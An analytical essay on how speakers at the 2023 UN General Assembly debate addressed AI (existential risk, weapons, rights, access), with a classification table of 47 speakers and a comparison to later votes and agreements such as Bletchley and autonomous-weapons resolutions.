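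Gil also said that states could not accept the use of these technologies to "destabilize legitimate governments". A rule against such use would be risky, because every government considers itself legitimate, and Venezuela's had jailed many of its critics. The rule might help a country remove a foreign network of fake accounts, but it might also help a president remove an opposition party's posts about a rigged election.

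Denis Moncada, the foreign minister of Nicaragua, demanded a share of AI for the peoples whose "blood and resources" had made the "advances of the conquerors" possible. He argued that colonial powers grew rich on other people's land and labour and that this wealth paid for science, so the descendants of the colonised own part of the result. Kakubo and Marsudi asked for help because their countries needed it, but on Moncada's reasoning Nicaragua would be entitled to its share even if it were rich. He did not say how to calculate that share.

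Moncada also thought the name "artificial intelligence" pretentious, since the technology is itself a product of human intelligence. He said that in the hands of "the malevolent" such technologies were weapons of mass destruction against countries and peoples. Diplo's summary leaves out this warning and reports only that he defended everyone's right to benefit from science, so a reader would think he had simply argued for access.

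### Rights, democracy and work

On 20 September, Boric told the Assembly that a few hours earlier a mother had gone to the police because a group of boys at school had used AI to make pornographic images of her daughter and shared them. His example, which Dowden would have classed as misuse, was about harm already done to one child, whereas most speakers on AI discussed whole populations or the future.

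Boric said that people have a right to privacy and integrity, and that new technology can create new injustice if societies get it wrong. He wanted states to agree on an ethical framework that brings human rights into the research and development of new technologies. Developers who took that seriously could build image software that refuses to make such pictures. This would not stop boys who download a free program and remove its restrictions, and Chile's own criminal law would do more to deter them than a UN framework. But the software's makers and the websites that host the pictures are often abroad, where Chilean courts have little power, so Boric had some reason to raise the matter at the UN.

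Nataša Pirc Musar, the president of Slovenia, also wanted human rights to guide technology, from its design to its "decline". She said that private companies had to commit themselves honestly, and she wanted the Global Digital Compact built on this approach. The rules she wanted would not hold back research and the economy or put people at risk. She did not say what to do when those aims conflict, such as when a medical program needs to learn from thousands of patients' private records.

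Archbishop Paul Gallagher of the Holy See said it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. He feared that discriminatory systems would harm the most fragile and excluded people. Taken strictly, his principle would forbid a bank from letting software alone reject a mortgage application.

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly that "our democracy cannot survive if we do not have the same facts", and she called for regulation so that generative AI would serve good purposes and not evil ones. AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce. A less obvious danger is that people who know how good the fakes are can dismiss a genuine recording, such as one of a minister taking a bribe.

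Mottley conceded that AI was not an immediate concern for many, because the climate crisis was taking up the world's attention. She also reminded the Assembly how many people were going hungry. A prime minister can believe that AI is dangerous and still use her fifteen minutes to talk about climate and hunger, so comparing how much each leader said about AI may not show how worried they were.

Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, wanted a digital transformation built around people and their rights, and he offered to host any future international AI agency. He said that AI's vast possibilities did not outweigh its risks, a bleaker judgement than most speakers made, but he did not name the risks.

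Prime Minister Samuel Matekane of Lesotho briefly addressed both access to technology and rights. According to the United Nations, he said that technology was key to fighting disease and that digital access had drawn more people, especially women and girls, into civic life. He added that rural communities still lacked full access, which deepened inequality, and that governments had to deal with clear threats to safety and privacy. Peltz lists him among the leaders worried about AI, though in the UN's account he was talking about digital tools in general.

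Argentina's president, Alberto Fernández, said that robots and AI were forcing societies to rethink education, production and how to preserve jobs. Diplo reports that he considered this the biggest challenge. Meloni had a darker view of the same change, while Fernández's interest in education suggests that he still expected there to be jobs worth training for.

### Who should write the rules?

China's vice-president, Han Zheng, mentioned AI in only one sentence. In China's official text, he supports the UN as "the main channel" for creating a widely accepted framework and standards for AI, with "full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries". Diplo missed the sentence and called China "curiously silent" on digital matters.

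The first part of Han's proposal would give every state a say, whereas Dowden wanted to work through the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, none of which included China. In 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected more bluntly that AI governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". The second part would protect each government from interference by the others. If a UN standard required chatbots to answer political questions freely, China could reply that the standard did not respect its practices. Boric and Pirc Musar wanted a framework that protects people's rights, and such a framework is hard to combine with a promise not to interfere in how any government treats its people.

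India's external affairs minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said the conclusions of the G20 summit, which India had just hosted, had given priority to the responsible use of AI. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes developing countries, so the objection to Western clubs only partly applies to it. But it suits India better than it suits most of the countries in this section. India has considerable influence among the twenty or so members, while Lesotho and Barbados have no seat of their own.

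Germany belongs to both the G7 and the G20, yet its chancellor, Olaf Scholz, agreed with Han that the UN was the right place. In *Speech by Federal Chancellor Olaf Scholz at the 78th General Debate*, Scholz (2023) argued that only the UN could fully achieve universal representation and equality among states. He also warned against "cooperation only among the like-minded". Dowden used a similar phrase with approval three days later.

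### Germany's two worries

Scholz raised AI while discussing how all of humanity could benefit from new technology. He said AI offered tremendous opportunities but could "cement the division of the world" if only a few people benefited, if access was limited to richer countries, or if algorithms took account of only part of reality.

The last of these can do harm even where everybody has access. A program that learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs of pale skin may miss it on dark skin, so a Zambian clinic that got the program free would still get a worse product than a German one. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said at a UN side event that week that countries which earlier technology had left behind needed to see their languages, cultures and histories represented in the development of AI.

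Scholz said that Germany was therefore promoting discussion of the Global Digital Compact. In the next sentence, he asked for talks on generative AI as a weapon. Both remarks come from one short passage about AI, most of which concerns inequality, but Diplo filed them under different headings, which makes them look like separate positions. He did not mention extinction or machines escaping control, and he called climate change the greatest challenge of all.

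### Should access come first?

The clearest argument for putting access first came from outside the Assembly hall. Olatunbosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister who had asked whether countries like his would keep pace with the West, also complained that "even the conversation on governance has been led from the West". Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Peltz that the discussion had to move beyond "promise and peril" and make access and opportunity central too.

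The benefits of AI were already visible at Makerere University in Uganda, where the computer scientist Rose Nakasi and her colleagues were using it to diagnose malaria. A 3D-printed eyepiece let a phone camera photograph a blood sample through a microscope, and software then picked out the parasites. They designed the system for places with too few pathologists. Patients there are already dying because they aren't diagnosed, while nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe will ever happen.

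A country that starts late may also never catch up, because a company with many users collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more users. In the Assembly's committee on economic matters that autumn, one speaker warned that a few technologically advanced economies might permanently dominate the data economy. The United Nations reported that most of the speakers who followed said the digital gap was widening. Etcheverry was more hopeful and thought AI might close gaps that earlier technologies had opened.

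Tijani's remark about governance adds a political reason. If rich countries write the safety rules, they may forbid others to build what they already have, and poor countries cannot tell whether a rule is a sincere precaution or an attempt to keep a lead.

The reply is that a catastrophe would reach poor countries too. A virus designed with AI's help would spread to Nigeria as surely as to Britain, and Nigeria would have fewer hospital beds and probably get the vaccine later. Scholz told the Assembly that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought inflation, scarce fertiliser and hunger to people around the world. A war between great powers set off by automated weapons could do far worse. Small island states described a similar unfairness on the last day of the debate, when their representatives complained that they had done the least to cause climate change and were facing its effects first,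 according to the United Nations' *With Planet ‘Under Siege’, Member States Must Safeguard Earth’s Natural Resources*.

The strength of the reply depends partly on numbers nobody has. Suppose AI in clinics would save 10,000 lives a year in a country of 20 million people. If AI also had a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, the country's expected loss would be 20,000 lives a year, twice the gain. At one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 2,000, a fifth of the gain.

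But a small country has to consider how much it can change, which favours access even at the higher figure. Suppose its diplomats could reduce the one in 1,000 risk by 1%. That would save an expected 200 of its own people a year, far fewer than the clinics would, and 80,000 people worldwide. So a government that cares only about its own citizens has a good reason to concentrate on clinics and leave preventing a catastrophe to others, and if every government reasons this way, nobody works on it. The countries that build the most powerful AI are in a different position, because they can reduce the risk directly.

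Often a country does not have to choose between access to AI and safety. Nakasi's malaria software needs nothing close to a superintelligence, so a limit on the most powerful models would not affect it. Nakasi expected AI to do a lot of good "once it is well regulated". The two aims do conflict over the most capable models. If a company lets everyone download one, a Nigerian start-up can build on it without asking permission, but so can a terrorist, and nobody can take it back. In asking for "safe and secure" technology, Marsudi assumed that a country can have both access and safety, which is true of a malaria test but much less certain for a model that could help design a virus.

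In the same interview, Gill also said that a common understanding of the risks would be "a very important outcome". Tijani's complaint about who leads the conversation gives Nigeria a reason to demand a place in the talks on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't imply that the risk is small.

### Rich fears and poor needs

Leaders from outside the rich world also warned of grave dangers from AI. Somalia's prime minister called its threats "terrifying", and the circulated text from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a middle-income country, listed AI among the existential threats. Moncada claimed a share of the technology and compared it to weapons of mass destruction in the same passage.

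Sweden and Germany are among the world's richest countries, but their speakers didn't mention extinction. Sweden's Billström put the Sustainable Development Goals before the risks, and Germany's Scholz mainly feared that AI would worsen inequality. Singapore is even richer per person. Its speaker gave the debate's best account of accidental war and also asked for a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

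Speakers from rich and poor countries differed more in what they requested than in what they feared. Kakubo asked for affordable internet because many Zambians can't afford access, while Yoon could offer help because South Korea had the resources. But Slovenia and Barbados both worried about disinformation, and Italy and Venezuela both objected to concentrated power.

Even Dowden, whose speech came closest to the stereotype of rich countries' fear of AI, told the Assembly that AI could raise crop yields and empower millions of people in every part of the planet, though he did not say who would pay for their internet access.

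## How many speakers raised AI, and how do they divide?

Roughly 40 to 50 of the 194 speakers in September 2023 raised AI. Five described it as an existential danger or as beyond human control. Of those five, only Netanyahu and Ralph Gonsalves of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines led governments.

### Why the published counts differ

Peltz reported for the Associated Press that more than 20 speakers raised AI, while Diplo gave a total of 39 in *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*, a summary on its news site, Digital Watch. The figures are compatible because "more than 20" only sets a minimum. Peltz was also writing before the last day, but only five people on Diplo's list spoke that day, for Cameroon, Canada, the Holy See, India and Nicaragua. The other 34 had already spoken when her article appeared.

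Diplo also defined AI loosely. It counted speeches about autonomous weapons, so its total includes Gaston Browne of Antigua and Barbuda and Enrique Manalo of the Philippines. Diplo and Peltz both counted Samuel Matekane of Lesotho, who seems to have been talking about digital tools in general. Without these three, Diplo's total would be 36.

Diplo's partly automated method also missed some speakers. The list of 39 on Digital Watch Observatory omits seven delegations whose remarks on AI appear in Diplo's daily coverage: Indonesia, Morocco, Slovakia, Turkmenistan, Ukraine, Uruguay and Zambia. It also omits China's vice-president, Han Zheng, as well as Namibia and East Timor, which Peltz mentions. Adding these ten brings the total to 49.

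Diplo counted 94 speakers who raised any digital subject, including 44 on digital development and 23 on cybersecurity. A minister who only promised to put government services online would be among the 94 but not the 39 who raised AI.

### What share of the debate was this?

Associated Press' *2023 United Nations General Assembly* (2023), the best source for the total, counted 194 speakers. All 193 member states spoke except Afghanistan, Madagascar, Myanmar and Niger. The other five speakers were the three observers, Secretary-General Guterres and the Assembly's president, Dennis Francis. *Leaders Reflect on UN's Institutional Challenges as High-level Week Ends* (2023), from the Canadian research institute IISD, gives a consistent figure of more than 190.

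Diplo counted 39 speakers who raised AI, or 20 per cent of the 194 speakers. The stricter count of 36 would be 19 per cent, and the fuller count of 49 would be 25 per cent. Without Guterres and Francis, who were not part of the general debate proper, the share is still 20 per cent (38 of 192). For member states alone, it is 19 per cent (36 of 189).

A count of speakers gives Oliver Dowden's 1,700 words on AI the same weight as a single sentence from Canada's ambassador. Digital Watch also measured word volume, and found that digital subjects of all kinds made up 2.51 per cent of the words in the speeches. The Associated Press put the running time of all the speeches at about 3,728 minutes, so digital subjects took up roughly 94 minutes. Dowden spent about 17 minutes on AI and Netanyahu six, which together is probably about a quarter of the time spent on digital subjects.

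### How does 2023 compare with 2017?

Peltz counted three speakers on AI in 2017, which matches Guterres's recollection that he and two others raised it. Neither Peltz nor Guterres named the other two. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an academic paper, describes a rise from two mentions in 2017 to about 39 speeches in 2023, but it counts Guterres only in the second figure. The rise is thirteenfold (from three to 39) if he is counted in both years and nineteenfold (from two to 38) if he is left out of both. These multiples are large mostly because the 2017 number was so small.

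The comparison also leaves out the years in between. Diplo's records show that France talked about AI in 2018 and 2020, so the subject had come up before ChatGPT. France did not mention digital matters in 2023.

In 2017 Guterres was worried about AI's effects on jobs and society rather than about control. Digital Watch's *United Nations General Assembly* (2017) quotes him as saying that AI could dramatically improve living conditions but could also dramatically affect labour markets and the fabric of society.

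### Rules for sorting the speeches

The table below covers 47 speakers. It leaves out Namibia and East Timor because Peltz did not report what they said about AI. Only words spoken aloud count, read in context, and a speech can belong to several classes:

- Existential: the speaker called AI a threat to humanity's existence, or said that people might be unable to control it or the danger it brings.
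- Alarm: the speaker called AI threatening, risky or worrying but named no particular harm. Calling it a "challenge" is not enough.
- War: the speaker talked about AI as a weapon, or as a danger to peace or international security.
- Rights: the speaker said that AI could harm rights, democracy or jobs, or that rules for AI must protect them. Complaints about power in the hands of a few belong here.
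- Access: the speaker said that AI could help people or countries develop, or that some might miss its benefits.
- Rejection: the speaker argued against being alarmed about AI.
- None: the speaker raised AI without doing any of these things.

The third column shows who counts as a head of government. The president leads the executive in Argentina, Chile, South Korea, Turkmenistan, Uruguay and the United States. A prime minister formally heads the government in Bulgaria, North Macedonia, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine. The last eight rows are the speakers missing from Diplo's list.

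| Delegation | Speaker and office | Head of government | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Xavier Espot Zamora, head of government | Yes | Access |
| Antigua and Barbuda | Gaston Browne, prime minister | Yes | War |
| Argentina | Alberto Fernández, president | Yes | Rights |
| Austria | Alexander Schallenberg, foreign minister | No | None |
| Barbados | Mia Mottley, prime minister | Yes | Rights |
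| Bulgaria | Rumen Radev, president | No | Rights |
| Cameroon | Lejeune Mbella Mbella, foreign minister | No | None |
| Canada | Bob Rae, ambassador | No | Alarm |
| Chile | Gabriel Boric, president | Yes | Rights |
| Costa Rica | Arnoldo André, foreign minister | No | War |
| Ethiopia | Demeke Mekonnen, deputy prime minister | No | None |
| European Union | Charles Michel, president of the European Council | No | War |
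| Germany | Olaf Scholz, chancellor | Yes | War, access |
| Holy See | Archbishop Paul Gallagher, top diplomat | No | War, rights, access |
| Iceland | Thórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörd Gylfadóttir, foreign minister | No | Rights |
| India | Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, external affairs minister | No | None |
| Israel | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister | Yes | Existential, war, rights, access |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni, prime minister | Yes | Rights |
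| Japan | Fumio Kishida, prime minister | Yes | None |
| Lesotho | Samuel Matekane, prime minister | Yes | Rights, access |
| Malta | Robert Abela, prime minister | Yes | Rejection, access |
| Monaco | Albert II, prince | No | Existential, war, access |
| Nepal | Pushpa Kamal Dahal, prime minister | Yes | War |
| New Zealand | Nanaia Mahuta, foreign minister | No | War |
| Nicaragua | Denis Moncada, foreign minister | No | War, access |
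| North Macedonia | Stevo Pendarovski, president | No | None |
| Philippines | Enrique Manalo, foreign secretary | No | War, rights |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Ralph Gonsalves, prime minister | Yes | Existential, war |
| Serbia | Aleksandar Vučić, president | No | Access |
| Singapore | Vivian Balakrishnan, foreign minister | No | War, access |
| Slovenia | Nataša Pirc Musar, president | No | Rights, access |
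| Somalia | Hamza Abdi Barre, prime minister | Yes | Alarm |
| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Yes | Access |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez, prime minister | Yes | Alarm |
| Sweden | Tobias Billström, foreign minister | No | War, rights, access |
| United Kingdom | Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister | No | Existential, rights, access |
| United Nations | António Guterres, Secretary-General | No | Existential, war, rights, access |
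| United States | Joe Biden, president | Yes | Rights |
| Venezuela | Yván Gil, foreign minister | No | Rights |
| China | Han Zheng, vice-president | No | None |
| Indonesia | Retno Marsudi, foreign minister | No | Access |
| Morocco | Omar Hilale, ambassador | No | Access |
| Slovakia | Zuzana Čaputová, president | No | Rights |
| Turkmenistan | Serdar Berdimuhamedow, president | Yes | Access |
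| Ukraine | Volodymyr Zelensky, president | No | War |
| Uruguay | Luis Lacalle Pou, president | Yes | Access |
| Zambia | Stanley Kakubo, foreign minister | No | Access |

### The hard cases

Albert II of Monaco is in the existential class because he used the word "existential" about AI, though his examples were mild. Guterres is included for his Rubicon warning, Dowden for his own remark about losing control of the machines, and Gonsalves only for his spoken aside about AI's "seemingly uncontrollable chariots".

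Abela is in the rejection class because he mentioned machines taking over only to argue against fear. Biden and Meloni are not in the existential class, because Biden's phrase about technology governing people concerned regulation and Meloni feared unemployment and concentrated power. Mahuta is not in it either, because the "catastrophic harm" she warned of could leave humanity intact.

Dahal did not mention war, but his term "dual use" implies military use. Moncada's "weapons of mass destruction" may have been a figure of speech, but he did call these technologies weapons against countries and peoples. Digital Watch Observatory lists India as worried about autonomous weapons, probably by mistake, because Diplo's longer summary attributes that worry to five other states and not to India.

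Compared with Diplo's list under "Existential threat?", the existential class drops Abela and adds Albert and Guterres.

### The totals, and a strict count of heads of government

Of the 47 speakers, 20 fall under access, 17 under rights and 16 under war. Five are in the existential class, three expressed unspecified alarm, one rejected alarm and seven did none of these things. The counts add up to more than 47 because some speakers fall into more than one group. Four of the five in the existential class also talked about AI's benefits or unequal access to technology.

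The strict count covers only the 19 heads of government. It excludes Dowden, who was a deputy, Guterres, who leads no country, and Albert, whose government has a separate head. Eight of the 19 fall under access, seven under rights, five under war, two under existential and two under alarm. One rejected alarm, and Kishida fits none of these groups.

The 19 cannot be expressed as a share of all the heads of government who spoke, because nobody has published a suitable total. UN Geneva's *General Debate ends with UN focused on challenges ahead* (2023) gives preliminary attendance figures of 88 heads of state and 42 heads of government, but it presumably counts presidents who hold both offices only as heads of state.

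The United Nations counted 136 heads of state or government among the speakers, and 26 of them (19 per cent) are in the table. Of the other 58 speakers, mostly ministers, 21 (36 per cent) are in the table. Heads of state or government were therefore less likely to raise AI than lower-ranking speakers. One possible reason is that the speaking order favours rank, so many ministers spoke later in the week, when AI was already a common subject.

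### What changes if one case moves?

Reclassifying a single speaker leaves the total at 47 but can greatly change the smallest classes. If Biden's phrase counted as a warning about loss of control, the existential class would rise from five speakers to six, and its heads of government from two to three. If Gonsalves's aside did not count, the class would fall to four, with Netanyahu as its only head of government. Removing Albert because of his mild examples would also reduce the class to four, but it would still include two heads of government.

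Counting Abela among those who warned of an existential threat, as Diplo does, would raise that class to six speakers, including three heads of government, and leave the rejection class empty. If Dahal's "dual use" meant only general misuse, he would move from the war class to the alarm class. The war class would then fall from 16 speakers to 15 (and from five heads of government to four), and the alarm class would rise from three speakers to four (and from two heads of government to three). Accepting Digital Watch Observatory's entry for India would raise the war class to 17 and reduce the number of speakers in no class to six.

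Between one and three heads of government therefore warned of an existential danger or loss of control, depending on how a single judgement is made. Even if the existential class had six speakers, the war, rights and access classes would each have more than twice as many.

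## Did governments act on what their speakers had said?

Many governments did, mostly where acting required little of them. Britain held its summit, the UN set up a scientific panel on AI, and most governments voted to discuss autonomous weapons. Israel joined other countries in warning of catastrophic harm from AI, but it abstained from a 2023 vote on autonomous weapons and later voted against UN texts on military AI.

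### How far is a speech evidence of belief?

Speeches at the general debate are fairly good evidence of a government's priorities. A spokesperson for Germany's mission told Baturo and colleagues that these speeches are "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member. Small states also use them to raise issues the Assembly isn't voting on, as Antigua and Barbuda did in 2014 when it complained that the United States was ignoring a trade ruling it had lost.

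But a government may also raise one subject to avoid another. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, studied how much states talked about development between 1970 and 2016. The most autocratic states discussed sustainable development more than states that were slightly less autocratic. The researchers suggest that these governments may have wanted to keep attention away from democracy and human rights. A leader with trouble at home could talk about AI for the same reason.

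Governments also use speeches to look good and to prepare the ground for a policy. Baturo and colleagues quote an older study's remark that states at these debates present themselves "exclusively in the guise in which they wish to be known". They also cite a memo in which Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, told President George W. Bush that his 2002 speech making the case for war with Iraq was brilliant and put them on "exactly the right strategy". The invasion followed six months later, so the speech was a good guide to what Bush would do, though not to the danger, because nobody found the weapons he had warned about.

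A speech cannot show how likely a leader privately thinks a risk is. Suppose three prime ministers give the Assembly the same warning that machines could escape human control. The first privately puts the chance at one in ten, the second at one in a thousand, and the third has never thought about it and is reading an aide's text. The verbatim record would be identical. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected warnings about extreme risks from officials and experts in both countries. They caution that public statements give no insight into what policymakers discuss in private.

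A government's actions are usually better evidence than its speeches of whether it takes a danger seriously, because they cost more. In an invented example, 30 of 100 governments take a danger seriously. If 18 of those 30 mention it in a speech, and 14 of the other 70 mention it for show, then 18 of the 32 that mention it are serious, or 56 per cent. If 15 of the serious governments pay for a laboratory to study the danger, and only five of the others do, then 15 of the 20 that pay are serious, or 75 per cent. The second share is higher because few governments will spend money on something they don't care about.

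A government's actions can also be a poor guide to how much it fears AI. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines could be deeply afraid of AI and still have no AI companies to regulate. And a government may race to build a technology it sincerely fears, as Netanyahu's remarks in California suggest.

### Who agreed that AI could be catastrophic?

The summit Dowden had announced opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, less than six weeks after his speech. That day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a joint text, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement".

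In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments said that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The risks they named were intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these risks arose partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the models hard to predict. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

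This is very close to what Dowden had told the Assembly, and much more explicit than anything Netanyahu said there about how control might fail. But the governments did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". A catastrophe need not be existential, so a government could accept the whole declaration while dismissing the idea that AI could end humanity.

Speeches did not reliably predict who would join. Of the 29 parties, 17 had a speaker who raised AI in September. The other 12 included Brazil, France, Kenya and Nigeria. Of the states whose speakers had described AI as an existential threat or as uncontrollable, Israel and Britain joined, but Monaco and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did not. Britain decided whom to invite, so their absence is not evidence that their speakers were insincere.

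Joining also required little of governments. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024. They agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ. They put a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI but created no way to enforce it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a pattern in texts like this one and the UN's, in which governments mention both enormous opportunities and serious risks. This makes agreement easier because optimists and pessimists can both find their views in the text.

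A smaller group went further the next day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed cooperation between governments and AI companies on testing new models. The group included Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Italy and Germany, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. Israel and China were not in it. Israel may not have been asked to join, but testing powerful models was the part of the summit that dealt most directly with the danger Netanyahu had ranked highest.

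Besides signing, Britain turned its Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which hires researchers to test companies' models. An insincere government would be less likely to take such a costly step. But Sunak did not make the tests compulsory, and he said he was in no rush to regulate.

President Biden had told the Assembly that AI systems should be safe before companies release them. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but a company could report a worrying result and still release the model. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

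### How did they vote on autonomous weapons?

On 22 December 2023, the full General Assembly voted on the resolution that Costa Rica's foreign minister had announced in September. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records 152 votes in favour, four against (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia) and 11 abstentions.

| Country | Joined the Bletchley Declaration | Backed the testing statement | Vote on 22 December 2023 |
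|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Yes | No | Abstained |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | In favour |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | In favour |
| United States | Yes | Yes | In favour |
| Costa Rica | No | No | In favour |

A vote in favour committed a government to very little. In wording quoted by Human Rights Watch, the Assembly acknowledged the "serious challenges and concerns" raised by new military technology, including AI. According to the United Nations, it stressed the urgent need to address them and asked Guterres to collect states' views in a report. It did not ban anything or open negotiations on a treaty, so the United States and Britain could vote for the text without giving up any weapons.

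Costa Rica's vote matched its speech exactly. Singapore's did too, because Balakrishnan had asked only for UN talks on oversight and precautions, and the resolution was a step towards them.

Thirteen of the speakers who had raised AI as a weapon or a danger to peace represented UN member states. Eleven of those states (85 per cent) voted for the resolution, Israel abstained, and Antigua and Barbuda did not vote. Of the other 180 member states, 141 (78 per cent) voted in favour. Governments that had warned the Assembly about AI in war were therefore only slightly more likely than others to support the resolution.

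Antigua and Barbuda's absence is odd, because Gaston Browne had asked for more than any other speaker. The reason was probably practical, as the vote took place on the Friday before Christmas and 26 states missed it, many of them small, with few diplomats in New York. A year later Antigua and Barbuda voted for the next resolution on the subject, which passed by 166 to three with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

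Ukraine and Nicaragua moved the other way, voting in favour in 2023 and abstaining in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Ukraine's change is easy to understand, because it was fighting a larger army and depended heavily on drones. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, which also feared Russia, switched to abstaining in the same vote. Nicaragua's change is harder to reconcile with its speech, in which Denis Moncada had compared such technologies to weapons of mass destruction. However, he had objected to them in the hands of "the malevolent", which allows for their use by friends.

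### What changed by 2025 and 2026?

The United States reversed its position in late 2025. That December, the Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, for a new resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution encouraged more discussion and urged the states negotiating in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement. It asked for more than the 2023 resolution had, but still not for a ban.

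The same two countries opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 to five. Its main practical effect was to set up informal talks in Geneva. The Netherlands and South Korea had proposed it, and the United States had supported their text a year earlier. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the United States explained that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, described this resolution and a companion one on nuclear weapons as pioneering efforts by states to understand what military AI might lead to.

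The companion text concerned AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until countries have given up nuclear weapons altogether. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

Balakrishnan had talked about this danger, a machine that acts in a crisis before any leader can. The five governments that voted against the resolution would not accept this commitment from the Assembly, but their votes don't prove that they want machines to fire missiles, or show how worried they are about accidents. Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also covered communications systems, where an air force might want AI to sort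 signals or spot a fault, and nuclear powers dislike it when other countries make demands about their arsenals.

In October 2023, weeks after the general debate, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for such a treaty. States missed the deadline. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding.

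According to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Before the meeting, seven countries, including Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations. New Zealand's position fits Nanaia Mahuta's request in 2023 for international limits. Max Tegmark, who had explained the risk of extinction to Netanyahu in California, complained to CNA that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

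### What did the March 2024 resolution add?

On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in general, on safe, secure and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, so there is no roll call to show how governments' positions differed.

The General Assembly's resolution dealt with the subject that the largest group of speakers had raised in September. The Assembly said that AI could speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes its warning that "improper or malicious" design or use could bring risks. Wasil and Durgin quote its definition of trustworthy systems as ones that are, among other things, reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights. The Assembly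 also urged states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, which is roughly the framework that Chile's Gabriel Boric had asked for.

The resolution excluded military AI, which helps explain why every country could accept it. Israel and Russia had nothing to lose from a text about hospitals, schools and crops. Like nearly all Assembly resolutions, it is not binding, and it contains no agreed test for when a system is too dangerous to release. Kakubo of Zambia had wanted affordable internet and devices, but the resolution only encouraged richer countries to share technology and provided no money.

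China followed in July 2024 with its own resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote. Han Zheng had called the UN the main channel for AI rules in his 2023 speech. A month later, in October, China published a plan that backed UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI", as quoted by Wasil and Durgin. China's conduct at the UN matched its words reasonably well here, though both also serve its interest in a forum where the United States has one vote out of 193.

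### What did Israel do after Netanyahu's speech?

Netanyahu had asked the leading nations to deal with AI's dangers together, and his government did some of that on civilian AI. Besides joining the Bletchley Declaration, in September 2024 Israel signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy the day it opened for signature, alongside Britain, the United States and the European Union. The treaty looks a little like the code of conduct among "like-minded smarts" that he had described to Musk, but it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover defence.

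Israel chose light rules. In December 2023, its ministries of innovation and justice published a policy on AI regulation and ethics. They rejected a single law for all AI and preferred to let each regulator handle its own field, such as banking or medicine, with flexible standards where possible. The policy covered discrimination, privacy and human oversight. It was a reasonable plan for ordinary uses of AI, but it set no limits on the kind of self-taught machine that Netanyahu had imagined in control of humans.

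On 7 October 2023, fifteen days after Netanyahu's speech, Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began a long war in Gaza. Within weeks, the Israeli army said on its website that an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", was helping it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said before the war that such technology produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, while analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

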